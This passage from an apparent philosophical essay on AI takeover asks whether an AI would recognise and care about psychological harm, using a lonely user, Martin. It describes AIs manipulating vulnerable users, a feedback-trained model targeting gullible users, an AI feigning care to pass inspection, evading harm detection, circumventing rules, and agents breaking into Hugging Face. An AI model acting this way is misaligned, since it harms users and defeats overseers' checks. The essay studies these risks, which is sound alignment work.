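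Companion apps already give some idea of how the choice of reward matters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that popular apps answered 37% of goodbyes with tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased chat activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the effect, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A company that measured success by time spent chatting after the goodbye would therefore reward these tactics, while one that measured how many users remained a year later might not.

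Companies could also profit from distress. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes how the app Replika shows the user's companion behind the subscription screen and has the companion express pleasure when the user buys it something. The paper cites users' distress at losing an erotic roleplay feature as a sign of how much leverage such features give companies.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that closely resembles Martin's case. The researchers trained a language model to get approval from simulated users, some of whom wanted support for habits such as drug use. Only 2% of the users were gullible or over-dependent enough to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone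 else ordinary advice. It had to predict who would approve, but approval came immediately, and the training never reached the point where anyone's life got worse. A language model also simulated the users, so the experiment shows what this kind of reward can teach but provides little evidence about how often real people would respond this way.

### Why harm is harder to recognise than emotion

Harm depends on what would otherwise have happened, which even a perfect forecast may not include. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two medical treatments, and the same numbers can be applied to chatbots. Suppose half of all lonely users would become depressed without a chatbot. Chatbot A protects 60% of users and makes no difference to the other 40%, half of whom become depressed. Chatbot B protects 80% and depresses the other 20%, regardless of what would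 have happened to them without it. Both leave 20% of users depressed, but A harms nobody, while B harms 10% of its users, because half of the people it depresses would otherwise have been fine.

The theorem about general agents from 2025 implies only that an agent has learned how likely each outcome is after each action. In this example those probabilities are the same for both chatbots, so an agent could know them exactly and still not know which chatbot does harm. *Counterfactual harm* defines the harm of an action as the average of

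max{0, U(default) − U(actual)},

where U is how well off the person is, and the default is whatever the agent would otherwise have done. If the person is better off than they would have been, the harm is zero.

Somebody has to choose the default, and the choice affects how much harm is found. A chatbot that presses Martin for money once a week has harmed him very little if the default is a chatbot that does so every night, but it may have harmed him a lot if the default is an honest one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) reviews several rival definitions of harm and proposes one that also needs a default, a standard level of wellbeing. Both papers take U as given and leave open what makes a person's life go well.

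Psychological harm is also hard to recognise because a lasting change, unlike an emotion, cannot show in a single message. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people who talked to versions that sought a relationship found them 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than others found the colder versions. By the twentieth, this lead had shrunk to 4 points. The sadness people felt when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. After four weeks, talking to an AI had not discernibly improved their psychological or social health.

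These results do not amount to harm, because sadness at the end of a month-long experiment may soon pass. But anyone who judged the warm versions by the first conversation would have been too optimistic. A first conversation is roughly what people rate when companies train chatbots on user feedback.

Consent matters too. If Martin asks for an honest opinion of his poems and the answer makes him cry, the chatbot has probably not harmed him. If it gives the same opinion unasked, to make him doubt himself and rely on it more, it probably has. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about deference, which they think disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values. Children rightly defer to their parents, for example, and some adults choose relationships in which somebody else has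 authority. To recognise disempowerment, a system has to know what Martin values, which may differ from what he asks for.

The deepest difficulty is that harm makes a person worse off, and people disagree about what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually distinguish theories that wellbeing is pleasure, theories that it is getting what one wants, and theories that some goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The table applies these theories to two versions of Martin. In both, he has drifted away from his friends but feels as happy as he would have with them.

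| What wellbeing is | Martin wrongly believes that the chatbot loves him | Martin knows it doesn't and prefers it to people |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | No harm | No harm |
| Satisfied desires | Harm, because he wanted to be loved | No harm |
| Objective goods | Harm, because he lacks friends and the truth | Harm, because he lacks friends |

No record of Martin's moods or payments could show which row is right. A system might still recognise the clear cases, since trauma and severe depression are bad for people on all three theories. But the contested cases matter for takeover. Terrorising people into submission would harm them on any theory, but if people instead gradually handed over control and felt content about it, an AI that understood wellbeing as pleasure would not recognise any harm.

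Cases like the contested ones already occur on a small scale. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word, and a few later regretted it because the messages did not sound like them. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of a user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average.

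So if the tool's ratings are right, harm can feel good at the time. The tool rates only the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

### What language models learn from human writing

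Step 4 looks much stronger if the system is a language model, because such a model learns to predict human-written text before developers give it any task. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a model can more easily predict what a frustrated customer or a desperate character will say next if it represents the emotion. The text also contains a great deal about harm itself, in memoirs, court judgments, psychiatric manuals and advice columns. To predict these, a model has to learn which events people describe as traumatic, which they describe as merely upsetting, and where they disagree.

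In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AIs have to understand concepts such as "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" long before their training ends. Evolution could not have made humans care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, already has a concept of harm when developers start to shape its aims. Carlsmith hopes this makes the concept more likely to influence those aims, though he accepts that a system can understand a concept without it affecting what the system aims at.

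If this is right, the AI systems people now worry about most probably do recognise a lot of psychological harm. But they learned to do so from their training data, and would have learned it even if they had no prospect of taking over anything. A small language model that couldn't run a village shop can explain why deceiving Martin would be cruel. But a system trained only on payment records might become very good at getting money from him without having a concept of cruelty. Language models are therefore evidence for the conclusion of step 4, but not for the argument that anything able to beat people must have this knowledge. If developers found a way to build powerful systems without human text, the conclusion could be false too.

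The range of a system's tasks supports step 4 better than takeover does. Grimm and colleagues show that adding strategies and value functions reduces the number of models that are value equivalent to the truth. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, five suitably different strategies and ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 of the 1,900 probabilities free. With twenty independent value functions, only the true model is left. An AI that has to comfort bereaved people, assess compensation claims and write believable novels has many reasons to distinguish grief from contentment. A general system might therefore need to understand harm for its other work, even if taking over did not require it.

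### How well models recognise distress in users

The best evidence on current systems comes from simulated conversations with people in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the user's messages. The median model met 82.5% of the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis, and the best met 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2%, so a language model can lack this ability, or at least fail to show it in its replies.

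*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations, of up to 20 turns, which also covered domestic violence and substance misuse. Risks could emerge indirectly or get worse as the conversation went on. Across 125 versions of 33 models, the average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. Models were much less consistent at exploring the risk, which meant finding out what they needed to know about a user's situation. The average score for this was 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. o3 had a similar weakness in the persuasion game.

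In *K-Bench*, two clinicians who read the same conversation gave the same rating of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can say whether a model has recognised harm correctly.

Both tests mainly cover suffering that the user describes and the system didn't cause. A takeover would require noticing harm that the system itself is causing, perhaps slowly and to somebody who says they are fine. *DistressBench* comes closer to testing this in a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which people tried to make one small model fail. Reviewers found that the model committed a violation in 18 conversations, flattered the user to keep the conversation going in 15, and encouraged emotional dependence in 10. These rates don't apply to ordinary users, who aren't trying to cause failures, but the same model had passed conventional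 tests that only required it to refuse a single harmful request.

The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have a related weakness. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and they could not find one that tracks how a particular person feels throughout. The model can recover this from earlier parts of the conversation, but not from past conversations outside its context, which would contain much of the evidence of lasting harm.

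### Whether knowing suffering requires having felt it

Some people would say that a system without feelings can't really know what suffering is. On this view, it has only learned how the word "grief" relates to other words, as someone blind from birth might learn that red is the colour of blood and tomatoes. If so, step 4 would be false of every system without feelings, however well it did on the tests.

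Such a system probably would not know what grief is like, but it may not need to know this to recognise harm. A dentist who has never had toothache can tell which patients are in pain, how bad it is likely to get and which treatments will make it worse, because she has learned from what patients tell her and how they behave. A language model has had access to far more testimony about grief than she has had about toothache, and could use it to predict that deceiving Martin would hurt him and that he would mind very much.

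The objection is stronger for harms that nobody has yet described. Somebody who has felt grief might be able to imagine how a new kind of loss would feel, such as discovering that ten years of messages from a friend came from a machine. A system that had only read about grief would have to extrapolate from descriptions of other losses, and could badly misjudge how much worse this one is. People also misjudge experiences they haven't had, so the difference between them and the system looks like one of degree.

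It also isn't known whether current models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not imply any subjective experience, and Marks says the same of the ratings that models give. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the strongest evidence so far concerns concepts of emotions rather than complete emotions. People who stress feeling might welcome the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses largely the same patterns for an emotion whether the current speaker is a user, the assistant or a character in a story. This is a little like the shared circuit that Sutskever thinks humans use for themselves and others. However, the sharing is only partial, because the model uses a nearly unrelated set of patterns to represent the emotions of the other party to a conversation.

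Feeling may matter more for minding causing harm than for recognising it. That depends on whether knowing about suffering is enough to motivate an agent, which is a question about step 5.

### Knowledge that a system has but does not use

A doctor who knows that two drugs are dangerous together may still prescribe both at the end of a long shift, because the danger doesn't come to mind. Similarly, a language model might give an excellent answer when asked whether its plan would traumatise people, yet never check for this while making the plan. Step 4 would then be true only of the system's knowledge, not of what it recognises as it acts.

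*DistressBench* provides some evidence of a gap like this. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one specific step the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a suitable crisis service. In a sample of 200 such conversations, the model still offered the user some route to human help in 94.5% of them.

Rein and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the knowledge. For each failed criterion, they showed the model its own reply beside one that met the criterion. In one condition they asked which was the better message to send, and in another they stated the criterion and asked which reply met it. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but had not preferred it. It failed to tell the replies apart in only 4%.

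This seems to rule out simple ignorance as the usual explanation, but the models may not have merely failed to use what they knew either. When the missing step concerned sources of help, about 39% of their explanations argued that leaving it out was right. The replies alone don't show whether a model disagrees with clinicians about what a distressed person needs or hasn't thought about it.

Looking inside a system while it works might help to distinguish predicting people from recognising psychological harm. In one transcript examined by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user asked Claude how to get young people on low incomes to spend more on a game of chance. The user hadn't asked whether this would hurt them, but Claude's reasoning listed ways it could exploit problem gamblers, the "anger" pattern was active throughout, and Claude refused. At least in this case, knowledge of harm came up while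 the model was deciding what to do. The researchers chose the transcript from among those where the pattern was strongest, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Martin's chatbot might behave quite differently, since it sends thousands of payment requests a day and its training has never rewarded it for considering how they affect people. An inspector would have to look for signs that the chatbot recognises those effects while it is writing to Martin. Asking it afterwards would show only what it can say about harm once somebody has raised the subject.

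## The reply that an AI could understand harm and not care

Suppose the inspector finds clear signs that Martin's chatbot recognises, as it writes to him, that its next request for money will leave him worse off. The chatbot might send the request anyway. According to step 5 of the argument, a system that recognises harm has a motive to avoid it, so the chatbot should have some motive not to send the request. The best-known reply is that an AI could predict harm perfectly, and even call it harm, without the prediction counting against any of its plans.

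### Loosemore and Bensinger

The reply grew out of a dispute about instructions. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered an early version of Loosemore's argument about the dopamine drip with an essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a genie that grants a wish disastrously may understand exactly what the wisher meant and be pursuing something else, without being stupid or spiteful.

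Much of Bensinger's case concerns timing. Programmers choose an AI's goals at the start, when neither they nor the AI understands human values well. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023), Bensinger writes that this imperfect understanding continues to cause the AI's behavior long after the AI has outgrown it. The AI may later work out what the programmers should have written, but it still acts on the goals they gave it. They could add an instruction to adopt better values once it understands them, but they would have to write that instruction correctly too.

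In his 2014 paper, Loosemore objects that such stories depend on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The programmers tell the AI that its reasoning can go wrong and that the dopamine drip is a perfect example. The story continues only if the AI says it doesn't care. Loosemore argues that a capable AI would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its knowledge goes out of date and that it has to cut its searches short. He thinks an AI that knew all this and still treated its conclusions as final would contain a contradiction. It would notice the problem and rebuild itself to balance many weak constraints at once, as human brains do. He says there are about seven billion working examples of this design, all of them human, and no working example of a rigid, logical mind.

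*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online response to this part of the paper, denies that Yudkowsky's scenario involves any such certainty. On this reading, the AI listens to the protests, understands them and revises its beliefs, but carries on because nobody programmed it to want what the programmers want.

The reply seems right if the AI's goal is a fixed measure, such as the amount of dopamine in people's brains. A salesman on commission can learn that his customers regret signing without learning anything about whether he will be paid. But if the goal is to do what the programmers meant, the programmers' protest is evidence that the plan fails, and Loosemore is right that a clever AI would have to take it seriously. So the disagreement is about which goal the designers managed to give the AI, and the AI's cleverness doesn't settle that.

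Loosemore also discusses a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, in which the AI compares its goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with people before it acts would rewire them before asking. Yudkowsky was imagining a different kind of check, in which the programmers' satisfaction is a score that the AI raises by any means it can find.

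### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a more general form of this reply, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "orthogonal" here means that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

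Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and his argument relies heavily on this narrow definition. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but the man could still be very good at arranging to have all his operations on Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI that is indifferent to suffering might fall short of some higher standard of reason and still be very good at getting what it wants. The next section discusses whether fully understanding suffering would itself provide a motive to care about it, which is a question for moral philosophy.

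Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the thesis in 2025. In *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person learns to make cubes very efficiently, and keeps making them even after realising that cubes are boring. A different mind could use the same reasoning to make cubes for their own sake. Such a mind might get top marks in an ethics exam because it could work out which act is most moral, but it would still choose the act that led to the most cubes.

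The same reasoning applies to psychological harm. Tom could use what he knew about Ana's humiliation either to spare her or to take her job, and another mind could have the same knowledge and not use it at all. This is a good argument that knowledge without care is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would occur.

Indifference could be dangerous even if the AI's goal has nothing to do with people. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources, better technology and their own survival. Even an AI that wanted just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, unless something else it cared about gave it a reason to stop. Such an AI could harm people because they are made of matter it could use and because they might interfere.

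An agent also has a reason to keep its present goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An AI that cares only about counting grains of sand would count fewer if it began to mind hurting people, so it has a reason to prevent that change. This makes it doubtful that an AI would repair itself as Loosemore predicts, because it might well correct errors in its reasoning but would not see its goal as an error.

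### A choice with a weight on harm

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how knowledge and care combine. Suppose an AI gives each of its plans the score

p − w·h,

where p is the plan's chance of success, h is the harm the AI expects it to cause, and w is the weight the AI gives to harm. A manipulative plan has a 90% chance of success and causes 100 units of harm. An honest plan has a 70% chance and causes none, so it scores 0.7 whatever the weight.

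If w = 0, the manipulative plan scores 0.9 whether the AI expects 100 units of harm or a million, so the AI manipulates. With 100 units of expected harm, the two plans tie when 0.9 − 100w = 0.7, which gives w = 0.002. With any greater weight, the AI chooses the honest plan.

Now suppose the AI at first expects 50 units of harm, then learns that the true figure is 100. The table shows the manipulative plan's score before and after.

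| Weight on harm | Expecting 50 | Expecting 100 | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Manipulates either way |
| 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Manipulates either way |
| 0.003 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Manipulates until it learns the true figure |
| 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Honest either way |

Learning more about people changes the AI's choice only if w is between 0.002 and 0.004. Below that range, the AI doesn't care enough for the extra harm to matter, and above it, even the low estimate of harm would stop it. So part of the reassuring argument holds. If an AI cares somewhat about people, teaching it more about what hurts them can make it safer, and keeping it ignorant could lead it to do damage it would have wanted to avoid.

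The formula doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because it assumes that w and h can vary separately, and in some minds they might not. If Sutskever is right that people understand others with the same circuit they use for themselves, then in people that circuit may raise w as well as estimate h. But anyone who relies on step 5 has to show that estimating h and raising w are connected in the AI in question, and an accurate estimate of h doesn't show this.

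### Holding back because harm is costly

An AI with no concern for people may still treat them well. Suppose people see the harm and resist, which cuts the manipulative plan's chance of success from 90% to 60%. The honest plan is now better even for an AI with w = 0. This is *instrumental restraint*, avoiding harm only because it would interfere with another goal.

An AI that practises instrumental restraint has to understand harm quite well to know what will make people upset enough to fight back. From the outside it may look exactly like an AI that cares, but the two act differently when they can hide what they do. If people notice the harm with probability q, the manipulative plan succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.3q, so the AI will manipulate once q falls below two thirds. It might lower q that far by choosing lonely victims like Martin, who has nobody to tell.

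The difference also appears when the AI gets stronger. If resistance cuts its chance of success only from 90% to 85%, it will manipulate people even when it is certain they will find out, but an AI with w = 0.003 would still be honest. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and helps people as long as that is the best way to get more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct would "instantly take a sinister turn".

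Instrumental restraint may therefore protect people early in a takeover, while they can still stop the AI, but it ends when they need it most. Good behaviour early on is weak evidence about what would happen later. Carlsmith is more hopeful about how long people can make this restraint last. He distinguishes an AI's aversion to going rogue itself from its aversion to failing at it, and argues that people can keep the second strong by restricting what the AI can do. He thinks arguments for doom often assume that the AI can take over so easily that it hardly considers failure. He doubts that this will be true of the AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research.

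Self-interest might lead to real care in one way. Bostrom notes that an agent nobody trusts may miss out on good deals. If others can inspect its goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. An AI could likewise make avoiding harm a final goal. Suppose people give an AI computers only after confirming that its weight on harm is at least 0.003. Suppose also that no plan has more than a 30% chance of success without those computers. An AI with w = 0 would then do better, by its present standards, to start caring and settle for the honest plan's 70%. But this works only if the inspectors can tell real care from a good imitation. Otherwise the AI can pretend to care, get the computers and keep its 90%.

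### A goal that nobody wrote

In the genie stories, programmers write a goal and the AI carries it out exactly as written. Developers of language models instead adjust a model's behaviour with examples and rewards, so nobody writes down a value for w.

Barnett brings this criticism against MIRI's older arguments. He reads Bensinger as warning about an AI that cares too much about the goal it has, and pursues it exactly, while ignoring what its programmers intended. He also distinguishes understanding human values from giving designers a usable statement of them and from getting an AI to act on that statement. In the formula, an AI may be able to estimate h, designers may be able to access that estimate and put it into the score, and w may be greater than zero. Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand values. But he shows that they expected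 it to be hard to state those values in a usable form, and he argues that GPT-4 made this look much easier, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers. One possible support for the old argument was that humanity would be foreign to an AI that had developed with little exposure to it. Barnett quotes Soares conceding that this doesn't apply to language models. Soares adds that, as he remembers it, people had always expected an AI to work out what humans value, and thought the hard part was making it care.

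The criticism weakens the genie story as a forecast but doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, since w could be zero whether a programmer typed it in or training produced it. If training produced it, w is harder to find out, because there is no line of code to read.

A usable statement of human values may also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a model correctly recognises 99% of harmful plans. If a strong planner searches through a thousand harmful plans, about ten will look harmless to the model. If any of those ten works better than the plans that really are harmless, the planner will choose it, even though it gives great weight to the model's judgement of harm. So judgement that is good enough for advice might fail as the only barrier against a system searching for plans. Barnett replies to a version of this worry that demanding better than human moral judgement is unreasonable,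 and that the older essays didn't ask for it. He may well be right about the essays, but the planner would still find the harmful plans that the model misjudges.

### How likely care is

Showing that such an AI is possible does little to show what developers will produce. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but it is less convincing for a model that learned about harm from human writing before developers began to shape its aims. For this reason, Carlsmith expects human concepts to have more influence on those aims.

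Carlsmith adds that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting their idea of being helpful. He complains that worried researchers count each alarming incident as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't count the absence of more incidents as evidence that it is easy. Still, he thinks the underlying motives could plausibly be quite strange. Models would also behave well if they were holding back for strategic reasons or simply imitating kind people, so the evidence he cites shows their decent behaviour more clearly than the reasons for it.

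Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite, because they hold that current training methods tend to instil complicated and unintended preferences. They cite chatbots that encourage users' delusions as an existing example of understanding without caring. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a Reddit thread from April 2025 in which a user reported that their partner had come to believe, through ChatGPT, that they had the answers to the universe. The thread drew over 1,500 replies, many of them telling similar stories. These accounts suggest that chatbots can do serious harm, but they don't establish that the chatbot recognised a delusion while encouraging it. It may have had the knowledge to recognise the delusion but not used it.

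Byrnes (2026) makes a more systematic case for pessimism in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. If an AI could found a company and run it for years, something would have to explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, or it may have desires about the future and search for whatever actions fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

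Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't. Systems that learn from reward and plan ahead instead look for the highest score by any available means, which turns mild aims into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug people by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

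The formula shows what goes wrong in the case of lying. Suppose a company penalises its AI for harm with w = 0.003, which would be enough if people noticed every harm, but the penalty applies only when somebody notices. If people notice a tenth of the time, the AI learns instrumental restraint rather than the care the company meant to teach, and it expects a penalty for 10 units of harm instead of 100. The manipulative plan then scores 0.87 and wins. The company would have to raise the weight above 0.02, ten times the original threshold, and if the AI learned to avoid detection completely, no weight would be large enough.

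Byrnes then argues that superintelligence requires consequentialism, so either a new kind of AI will overtake language models or developers will change language models until they rely on consequentialism too. He imagines sealing millions of models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they invent new sciences as humanity did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that they would have to judge ideas by whether they achieve the models' aims, and that over the centuries this would dilute what they had learned from human writing.

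A commenter on the essay points out that companies already train language models increasingly with reward. Because these models began as imitators, they might develop into planners with humanlike goals. The commenter also notes that humans are consequentialists who invented science without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave humans those instincts and hopes programmers will find an equivalent, but he thinks nobody yet knows how.

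His argument makes it hard to believe that an AI would care about harm just because it plans well. But much of the experience he appeals to comes from the 2010s and earlier, when researchers were training agents that had never read anything and had no concept of harm to guide them. Reward can also corrupt a language model, as it did the one that learned to encourage gullible simulated users in their drug habits. Settling the matter would require knowing how quickly reward wears away the decency a model picks up from people, and whether developers can restore it. Neither Carlsmith nor Byrnes measures this.

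### Why some care may not be enough

In the worked example, a weight just above 0.002 is enough to make the AI honest. That result depends on h being the harm people actually suffer, and an AI might instead care about something that only resembles that harm.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight and an AI that has only some of them. Life under the first might be tolerable, since a billionth of the universe's resources would go a long way if the AI spent them as people wanted. Life under the second could be terrible, because an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people repeat the same best day forever. An AI that was fond of people might also want to improve them, much as people who love nature might still remove its parasites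 and the mosquitoes that kill children.

Suppose an AI measures harm by how unhappy people feel, and finds a plan to keep everyone sedated and content that has an 88% chance of success. People would lose their friends, their work and any say in the future, which might amount to 100 units of harm, but the AI counts none. The plan scores 0.88, which is higher than the honest plan's score. Raising w to 0.003, or even to 3, makes no difference, because the AI multiplies it by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares warn for similar reasons against assuming that an AI that acts kindly 95% of the time is 95% kind. Its measure may work well in ordinary situations and go badly wrong when it has the power to bring about extraordinary ones.

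This argument is most convincing for an AI that is free to reshape the world, because it can search an enormous range of futures for the one that scores best. An AI that answers letters or runs a warehouse has far fewer chances to find a plan like mass sedation.

Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that optimising very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing of value. But he wants developers to build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power instead. He thinks it should refuse because of the action itself, whatever the outcome. For example, an agent with a rule against lying won't lie now, even if it can foresee that not lying will lead it to tell five lies later.

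A rule of this kind removes the manipulative plan before the AI compares any scores. If the honest plan's chance of success falls to 30%, an AI that only weighs harm, with w = 0.003, now manipulates, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. An AI with the rule stays honest. Loosemore's check, in which the AI has to ask the programmers first, works the same way. A rule can also tolerate some error, since it doesn't have to capture everything that makes a life go well. Carlsmith compares such a rule to image-recognition software that works well enough for practical use but misreads certain odd pictures that would never fool a person.

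But an AI that badly wants some result will look for ways around the rule. If it may not lie, it can choose which truths to tell, as persuaders had to do in MindGames. Writers on AI safety call this problem the *nearest unblocked neighbor*, because the AI takes the closest harmful route that the rule doesn't cover. Carlsmith recognises the danger and thinks it is manageable while people limit the routes available. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such rules in AIs that are smarter than humans and have strange motives, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might need to try it.

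The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something a little like this when ethical objections stopped them from emailing a dataset's owner but not from breaking in.

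## Whether knowledge of suffering could move an agent by itself

An AI that scores its plans as p − w·h can estimate the harm h perfectly while w, its weight on harm, stays at zero. A defender of step 5 could object that no real mind works like this, because anything that fully understood what the chatbot was doing to Martin would already have some motive to stop. On this view, understanding h well enough would raise w. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether knowledge alone can motivate anyone.

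### The Humean theory of motivation

The classic argument that knowledge of suffering can't move an agent by itself comes from the 1730s. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason only discovers facts, mostly about what causes what, and that these facts move people only if they already care about something the facts involve. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the total wouldn't matter to him if he cared about neither debts nor money. When Martin's chatbot predicts that its next request will stop him sleeping, it has discovered a cause and an effect. If it wants only the money, his lost sleep will matter to it only when it affects what he pays.

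Hume thinks a desire can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a factual mistake, as when someone wants a fruit they wrongly believe is delicious, or it may lead the person to choose a means that won't work. Someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger has made neither mistake.

Most people who hear that a friend is in pain want to help, without noticing any separate desire. This seems to count against Hume, who answers that the desire is there but is too calm to notice. Benevolence and kindness to children, he says, often produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, human experience is a poor guide to other minds, because people who overlook the desire that moves them will tend to assume that anything that understands suffering must be moved by it.

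The modern version is the Humean theory of motivation, which Smith (1987) defended in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. It holds that a person is always moved to act by a pair of states, a desire for some outcome and a belief that the act will help bring it about. On this view, Martin's sister phones him because she wants him to be less lonely and believes a call will help.

Defenders of the theory often appeal to a difference in *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys jam when his list has honey on it, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective then writes "honey", the mistake is in the detective's record. Beliefs are like the record because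 they should change to fit the world, while desires are like the list because the person tries to change the world to fit them. An AI's knowledge of suffering is like the record, and making it more accurate doesn't give the AI any new desires.

This difference is hard to define exactly. Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception that contradicts it, whereas a desire tends to survive and makes the person try to change things. Sobel and Copp reply that an experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she knows the appearance is misleading. Smith could say that a belief disappears when the person believes the contrary, but then he would be using belief to define belief. Some desires also don't fit his account, since a fair-weather fan really wants her team to win but stops wanting it once the team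 starts losing.

These objections show that the definition is faulty, but not that beliefs can move people by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a more direct challenge. A single state of mind might have both directions of fit as long as they concern different things. For example, a good person might have one state that is both a belief that Martin's suffering ought to end and a desire for it to end.

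Brain research is unlikely to settle the matter soon. May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that evidence that a desire comes before every normal action wouldn't refute opponents of the Humean theory, since many of them think a belief about what one ought to do can produce the desire. The evidence would have to show whether the desire always comes before the belief.

Step 5 doesn't follow even if the Humean theory is false. A single case of a belief alone moving someone would refute the theory, but step 5 requires that knowledge of harm moves every agent able to take over, including agents built quite differently from people.

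### Judging that an act is wrong

Moral judgements are the most likely candidates for beliefs that always come with a motive. *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong necessarily has some motive not to do it. *Externalists* think the motive also depends on something else, such as wanting to be a good person.

Internalists can point out that people's motives tend to change when their moral judgements do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic until her friend Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. Most people would expect Jones to stop protesting. Internalists can explain this by saying that her old motive was part of her old judgement. Externalists can explain it too, if they assume that Jones wanted all along to do whatever was right.

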